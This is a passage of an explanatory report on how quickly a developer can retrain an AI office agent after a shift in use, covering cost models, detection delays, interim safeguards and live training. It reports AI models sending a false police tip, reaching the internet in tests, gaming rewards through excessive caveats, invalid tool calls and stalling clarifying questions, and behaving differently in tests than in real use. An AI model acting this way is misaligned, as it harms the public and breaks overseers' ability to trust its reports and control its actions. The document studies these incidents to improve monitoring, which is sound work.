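Every cost-based rule also depends on how the developer measures performance. V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. About 17.5% of flights were late. When they rewarded the program for overall accuracy, it made about 169 updates, and the model scored 0.18 on F1, a measure that combines the share of delays caught with the share of warnings that were right. When they rewarded it for F1, it made about 8 updates and the model scored 0.23. The program also beat a fixed schedule with the same number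 of updates. The prediction model was hardly better than chance under any rule, so the study is weak evidence about which rule is best, but it is clearer evidence that the choice of measure matters. An office agent's overall success rate would hardly change if its wrong payments doubled, so the developer should base retraining decisions on expected harm.

### Combining a schedule with alarms

A sensible default is to retrain on a fixed schedule, and sooner if a large change is confirmed. The schedule handles slow changes that detectors miss, and retraining early shortens the wait after a sudden change.

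The table compares the three approaches using the earlier costs. It assumes that detectors detect every jump after one week, never detect steady drift and raise no false alarms. In all three rows, staleness grows by an average of 8 units a week.

| Kind of drift (illustrative) | Every 5 weeks | Only after an alarm | After an alarm, or after 7 weeks at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift only | 40 | rises without limit | 42 |
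| Half steady drift, half jumps | 40 | 89 | 33 |
| Jumps only | 40 | 17 | 25 |

The combined rule performs best when steady drift and jumps both occur, and only slightly worse than the best rule when there is just one of them. This makes it a useful default, because developers seldom know in advance what kind of drift to expect. A lag of 3 weeks would add 24 to every finite figure in the table.

Most alarms should lead to a new estimate and a check of the logs, not immediate retraining. The developer can then compare the current staleness cost with the average weekly cost of its normal schedule, which is 40 in the example, and wait another week as long as the staleness cost is lower. Under steady drift, the staleness cost reaches 40 after exactly five weeks, so this test gives the same interval as the formula.

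Suppose C doubles from 4 to 8 cases a week, and retraining with the new weight would reduce the agent's failure rate on payments from 10% to 8%. This would prevent 8 × 50 × 0.02 = 8 units of harm a week, so the change can wait for the next scheduled run unless the policy was already quite stale. If the connector raises C to 40 cases a week, and retraining with the much higher weight would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 5%, it would prevent 40 × 50 × 0.05 = 100 units a week. The developer should then start retraining at once and restart the schedule from that date. When a launch is planned, as the connector's is, the developer can build the payment episodes beforehand.

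The developer needs a minimum gap between retrainings, so that a run of false alarms cannot use up the budget. Before each retraining, a person should rule out causes of the alarm that retraining would not fix, such as known launches, hazards that come in clusters and changes to the grader.

The evidence for this combination is indirect. Dasari's results support the schedule and the minimum gap, and those of Piaseczny and colleagues support retraining early after an abrupt change. Piet and colleagues combined regular retraining with a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks. On two kinds of attack missing from the training data, the monitor caught at least four times as many as the retrained classifier. Piet and colleagues suggest that people could use what the monitor finds to add examples to the classifier's training data. But Dasari lists a fixed schedule with extra triggered retrainings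 as future work, and none of these experiments used a language-model agent with rare hazards.

A developer can test the rules on its own records before choosing one. It would apply each rule to the past year's weekly hazard counts, as if the later weeks were still unknown, and add up the retraining and staleness costs. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose their thresholds in a similar way. Repeating the test with half and double the assumed values of K and c would show whether the choice of rule depends on those assumptions.

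## The lag before a retrained policy is in service

The lag is the time from a shift in use until a policy retrained for it is serving users. Until then, the old policy handles every session. In the office example, the payments connector has raised hazard C, a possible payment to the wrong party, to 40 cases a week. Suppose the stale policy fails in 10% of these cases and a retrained one would fail in 1%. Each week of lag then causes

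40 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 3.6 extra wrong payments

A 12-week lag causes about 43 wrong payments, and a 3-week lag about 11. If customers have to confirm payments during the 12 weeks, and this stops 90% of the wrong ones, about 4 remain. This simple check can therefore prevent more harm than cutting the lag from 12 weeks to 3. At a severity of 50 each, the 43 wrong payments amount to 2,160 units of harm, more than 20 times the cost of one retraining in the earlier schedule.

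### The stages of the lag

The table divides a 12-week lag and a 3-week lag into stages.

| Stage (illustrative) | Slow case, days | Fast case, days |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the first cases arrive | 3 | 1 |
| Graders and people find the cases | 4 | 1 |
| The developer confirms that the rate has changed | 7 | 2 |
| The developer estimates the new frequency and weights | 7 | 1 |
| Staff build training episodes for the new tool | 21 | 5 |
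| Training | 7 | 3 |
| Evaluation | 14 | 4 |
| Gradual rollout | 7 | 3 |
| Customers switch from old versions (average) | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 84 | 21 |

Logging takes as long as the slowest uploads. The time needed to find the cases depends on how often the graders run and whether they have a category for the hazard. Confirmation includes the detection delay and the time a person needs to rule out a changed grader or a cluster of related cases. The detection delay is short for a tenfold rise and several weeks for a small one.

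Calculating the new weight takes minutes, but a developer may wait for more data first. With one week of data, a count of 40 has a chance error of about 16%, which puts the weight of C off by about 3 percentage points. With two weeks, the error in the weight falls to 2 points. Waiting the second week results in 3.6 extra wrong payments, so the developer should start with the first week's estimate and adjust it later.

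Building episodes can be the longest stage when the tool is new. Staff have to create simulated suppliers, invoices and bank accounts, write a check that scores each payment, and test that the agent cannot earn the reward by cheating. If an old hazard has only become more common, the episodes already exist and this stage takes almost no time.

Training time depends on the length of the run and the queue for computing power. Evaluation time depends on how many situations the developer tests, how many results people check by hand, and how many reviews the company requires.

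A gradual rollout can reveal only common faults. If a tenth of sessions use the new policy, it meets hazard C 4 times a week. Even if retraining had failed completely and the policy still erred in 10% of those cases, the first wrong payment would take two and a half weeks to appear, on average. The tests before release therefore have to show whether retraining worked on hazard C, and the rollout needs to last only long enough to reveal common faults.

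Some customers pin a version and keep the old policy until they choose to switch. The number of wrong payments this adds depends on their share of hazard C cases, not their share of sessions. If they account for 20% of the cases and switch ten weeks after everyone else, the delay adds 0.2 × 10 × 3.6 ≈ 7 wrong payments. If they are mostly finance departments and account for half the cases, it adds 18. The developer can set an end date for old versions or ask customers with a payment tool to switch first.

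Stages can also overlap. In the slow case, staff could start building payment episodes as soon as graders find the first cases, without waiting for confirmation and a new estimate. This would save two weeks and prevent about 7 wrong payments. If the rise turned out to be a false alarm, the developer would have built some episodes early.

### Slow discovery

The slow case allows a week for logging and finding the first cases. Discovery has sometimes taken far longer, even when the records existed. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three of the four break-ins described earlier. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set of tests with internet access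 that the search had missed. These included the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for at least six months. The runs in the four incidents each lasted no more than about 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The method resembles the two-stage grading described earlier and has the advantage that nobody has to guess beforehand which records matter.

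Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) attributes the date to Anthropic, which had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to the police statement in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police 9 days later, on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

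On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms to real websites. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

All these events happened in tests or internal use, so they don't measure how quickly a developer would find a hazard in customers' sessions. But they are good evidence that someone has to search the right logs for the right thing, as well as keep them. If the office agent's developer took 72 days to notice the payment hazard, the stale policy would make about 37 extra wrong payments before anyone began work on new weights.

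### Delays inside a laboratory

Building and checking episodes can delay retraining even after the developer knows what it needs. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to decide each case. The wait grows as long as cases arrive faster than people clear them. If an office developer's teams submitted 50 environments a week and reviewers cleared 40, 100 would be waiting after ten weeks, and a new payment environment would wait two and a half weeks. The developer can move environments for a confirmed and serious change to the front of the queue.

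In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. After the July reports, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. If a month-long freeze began just as the payment episodes were ready, the office agent would make about 15 extra wrong payments. The freeze could still be worthwhile, given the harm that faulty episodes can do.

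A developer sometimes has to repeat part of a training run. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards, for example by adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. It lost only three days because it checked the model during the run. A developer who found the same fault only in the final evaluation might have to repeat the whole run.

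Evaluation takes time because so much depends on it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results inform whether a model is ready, which safeguards accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. The results can also shorten a later lag, because if they show that one policy handles invoices poorly, staff can start building training episodes for the next one.

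Formal reviews add further delay. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before its release to outside users. OpenAI has also proposed a check before or during training. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries.

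A stage of staff use can reveal common faults, but it would barely test hazard C, the payment hazard. Customers meet this hazard in 40 of every million sessions. At that rate, the office developer's staff would meet it less than once on average if they ran 10,000 sessions a week for two weeks. Staff could instead process prepared invoices, some with altered bank details.

A new tool can also create work for reviewers before anyone retrains the model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. Under such a rule, the payments connector could require one revision when it launches and another when the retrained policy is ready.

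The removal of alignment environments from Claude Mythos 5's training, described earlier, is a warning to developers against using a lighter review when only the hazard mix has changed.

### Cursor's live training

The coding-tool maker Cursor has reduced training, testing and release to a few hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it ships new checkpoints of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

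1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

The speed keeps training on-policy, meaning the data come from the same model Cursor is training. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison between groups of users, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

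Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, has an even faster cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other providers release a new model every few months. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

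Composer also exploited flaws in its rewards. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures went unpenalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Without a correction, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor saw the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. An office agent with a similar reward could learn to ask about every payment and pay very few invoices. It would also meet hazard C less often, so the hazard count would fall while the product got worse.

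Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work isn't done, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises the score. This argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but the office agent's customer may be pleased that an invoice is paid and learn weeks later that the money went to the wrong account. Live training would have rewarded the mistake in the meantime.

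A five-hour batch also contains too few rare hazards to learn from. At a million sessions a week, the office agent handles about 30,000 sessions in five hours. With the connector, these include an average of 1.2 cases of hazard C and 0.12 wrong payments. About 30% of batches would contain no case of hazard C, and only one in nine would contain a wrong payment. Giving wrong payments more weight would not help much, because most batches would still contain none and the rest would depend on a single example. Jackson and colleagues find that even their ordinary rewards are noisy enough to need large batches.

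The number of cases matters more than the number of hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle, so an event in 40 of every million requests would appear at least 1,000 times per cycle. The office agent would need 25 weeks to meet 1,000 cases of hazard C, and at a 10% failure rate it would make 100 wrong payments in that time. Simulated episodes provide the same practice without the wrong payments.

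Fast release is still useful for an agent trained on simulated hazards. If the office developer could train, test and roll out a policy within a day, the slow case would shrink from 12 weeks to about 8, and the extra wrong payments would fall from 43 to 29. A faster training system wouldn't shorten the remaining 8 weeks, which are spent finding the change, building the episodes and persuading customers to switch.

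### Protecting users during the lag

A developer can reduce the harm from a stale policy without retraining it. The table compares four measures over a 12-week lag. The effects are invented, and different assumptions would change the order of the measures.

| Measure (illustrative) | Assumed effect | Extra wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43 |
| Clearer instructions | Failure rate falls from 10% to 6% | 24 |
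| Payments only to suppliers paid before | Removes 70% of cases | 13 |
| Connector for only a tenth of customers | 7.6 cases a week instead of 40 | 8 |
| Confirmation step | Stops 90% of wrong payments | 4 |

**Confirmation steps** work only if a person or classifier notices the mistake. If people and classifiers caught wrong payments as often as they caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study, human approval would let through 37 of the 43 extra failures, and a classifier would let through 5. A human check should therefore show something easy to compare, such as the new bank details beside those the customer used last time.

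Confirmation also takes people's time. Suppose customers make 20,000 payments a week through the agent and spend 30 seconds confirming each one. They would spend 167 hours a week to stop 3.6 wrong payments, or 46 hours for each. If the agent asks only about new suppliers and changed bank details, there might be 2,000 confirmations that cover 80% of the cases. Customers would then spend 17 hours a week to stop 2.9 wrong payments, or about 6 hours for each. About 12 extra wrong payments would go through over the lag, compared with 4 if customers confirmed every payment. Customers might also give each request more attention if there were fewer of them.

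**Tool limits** do not depend on the agent's judgement or the user's attention. The connector can block payments to suppliers the customer has never paid, or payments above a set amount. A cap on the amount makes hazard C less severe but no less frequent. After the false police tip, Anthropic shut down the test process responsible and turned off internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Total limits like this are very effective, but they also stop the agent from doing the work.

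Limits can also target single actions. After the July reports, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its own test environments to detect attempts to probe or leave them. If the classifier flags an action, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The office developer could do the same when a payment request doesn't match the invoice. Because the classifier is separate from the agent, the developer can update it without waiting for a new policy.

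Instructions are usually the quickest measure, since the developer only has to edit the text that comes before each session, but people have to foresee what to forbid. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal details or make destructive submissions. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, which is how the model sent the false tip.

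Anthropic recommends wording a restriction as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a claim about the environment can be false. In all four break-ins, the prompt contained the false claim that the model had no internet access. For the office agent, "Do not pay a new supplier until the user confirms" is safer than "You can only pay approved suppliers".

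Policies differ in how much they respond to such information. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with added clues that the actions were unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The developer should therefore test a new instruction on the stale policy before relying on it.

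A staged rollout of the tool limits the number of people exposed. If a tenth of customers have the connector, that group meets hazard C 4 times a week and everyone else meets it 3.6 times. About half of the 8 extra failures in the table would have happened without the connector. This measure works only before or soon after launch, since customers who already rely on a tool will object to losing it.

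Measures can be combined, but they may miss the same cases. If clearer instructions and a confirmation step failed independently, only about 2 extra wrong payments would remain. A forged invoice good enough to fool the agent could also fool the person who confirms it, so the true number would probably be higher.

Delay makes these measures less effective too. If the confirmation step goes live one week after the connector, there are 7.6 extra failures over the twelve weeks, 3.6 of them in the first week. That is nearly twice as many as with the step in place from the start. Checks built into the connector also protect customers who have pinned an old policy.

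Interim measures can distort the next estimate. If the connector blocks payments to new suppliers and the developer counts only the cases that remain, hazard C appears to occur 12 times a week, and its weight comes out at 50% instead of 77%. A policy trained with that weight would get too little training on hazard C for when the developer lifts the block. The logs should therefore include blocked attempts. When the new policy is ready, the developer can lift the measures for a random group of customers first and compare that group with the rest.

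### Setting weights before a planned launch

The developer decides when the connector launches, so it can prepare the weights and episodes in advance. If the retrained policy goes live on the same day as the connector, this change has no lag.

The logs contain no payments through the new tool yet, and replaying old conversations cannot fill the gap, as described earlier. The developer can start from the hazard rate of a similar tool. Suppose the agent already places orders through a purchasing tool and meets a possible wrong recipient in one of every 333 orders. If the developer estimates from customers' accounting records that the connector will handle 20,000 payments a week, the same rate gives a forecast of 60 cases of hazard C a week.

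A rough forecast is good enough to improve the weights a great deal:

| Forecast cases of C a week (illustrative) | Weight of C |
|---|---|
| No forecast, launch weights kept | 25% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 40 (the true figure) | 77% |
| 60 | 83% |
| 80 | 87% |

Even a forecast that is off by a factor of two is much closer to the right weight than the old weight is.

A trial improves the forecast. If a random tenth of customers use the connector for two weeks, the trial provides as much connector use as 0.2 weeks of a full launch, with about 8 cases of hazard C. The gamma–Poisson model described earlier can combine this result with the forecast. If the developer trusts the forecast of 60 cases a week as much as an observation of 3 cases in 0.05 weeks of full use, the combined estimate is (3 + 8) ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 44 cases a week. The weight is then 79%, within 2 percentage points of the correct one.

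A trial can give a misleading estimate. Volunteers may give the agent bigger jobs than most customers would, so the developer should choose the trial group at random. A trial in two quiet weeks would miss the end-of-month invoices. Attackers may not target a tool until many people use it, and users may switch off approval once they trust the agent. The developer should treat the first weeks after launch as part of the trial and update the estimate as counts arrive.

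The failure rate is harder to forecast than the frequency. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

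For the office agent, an error of this kind would affect the decision whether to delay the launch, but not the training weights, which depend on frequency and severity. If tests suggest that the stale policy fails on 20% of payment cases and the true rate is 10%, the developer would expect 91 extra failures in 12 weeks instead of 43. It might then postpone a connector that a confirmation step would have made safe enough. Another set of models could do better in tests than in use, so the developer should compare its own agent's failure rates in tests and in use during the trial.

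Launching late also makes customers wait for the tool. In the slow case, it takes seven weeks to build the episodes, train and evaluate the new policy, and roll it out. The developer can run the trial during those weeks, with confirmation required for every payment, and open the connector to everyone when the new policy is ready.

### Learning while in service

Continual learning would remove most of the lag by changing the model's parameters while it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a hypothetical coding assistant. An assistant trained in January and then frozen has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats mistakes that a user has corrected a hundred times. A model that learned from those corrections would improve before the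 next release.

Cursor's developers add that real use is more accurate than simulation, because they can imitate a computer fairly well but find it much harder to imitate the person directing the agent. Live training avoids that error, and it can adapt a model to a particular company or type of work. Common tasks would also count in proportion to their current frequency, so nobody would have to re-estimate that frequency as it drifts.

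The main objection to changing a model every day is that safety evaluations would soon describe a version nobody is using. Evaluators currently test a fixed model, and their results hold until the next update. Further learning could also erase safety training, because the same parameters determine both the model's abilities and its safe behavior.

The Initiative gives the example of users who object when a model refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if nobody is attacking it. The office agent could lose its caution in the same way, because nearly every customer who complains about a payment check is paying a genuine invoice. An agent that learned from those complaints would stop checking, and wrong payments would be too rare and come too late to correct it.

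Constant testing is only a partial answer, because a model that also learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Outside evaluators would also struggle to keep up. METR's initial agreement to investigate the four Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks, and a service that shipped a checkpoint every five hours could release about 270 in that time.

Cursor's method is a middle course. It tests each checkpoint before deploying it, which partly answers the objection, but a series of small changes could still go unnoticed. Suppose each checkpoint raises the office agent's failure rate on payments by 0.01 percentage points. With 2,300 test situations and a failure rate near 1%, the chance error is about 0.2 points, so comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would not show the change. After 100 checkpoints, or about three weeks, the failure rate would double from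 1% to 2%. The developer would be much more likely to notice if it compared every checkpoint with the last policy that had a full evaluation.

One of the Initiative's proposals would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A larger change would trigger a new evaluation. Other proposals are to log what the model learns, keep the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn, and give auditors continuous access. Researchers might also check whether the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update, but current methods for finding those mechanisms assume a fixed model. The Initiative considers none of these proposals fully developed. It wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

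Live learning brings little benefit to weigh against these risks when hazards are rare, because the office agent meets too few payment cases to learn from them quickly. It is easier to justify for common matters, such as a customer's preferred format for reports. A developer who wants frequent updates can train the agent on those matters from live use and include simulated payment, deletion and planted-instruction episodes in every update, so that the agent keeps practising situations that a five-hour batch may not contain.
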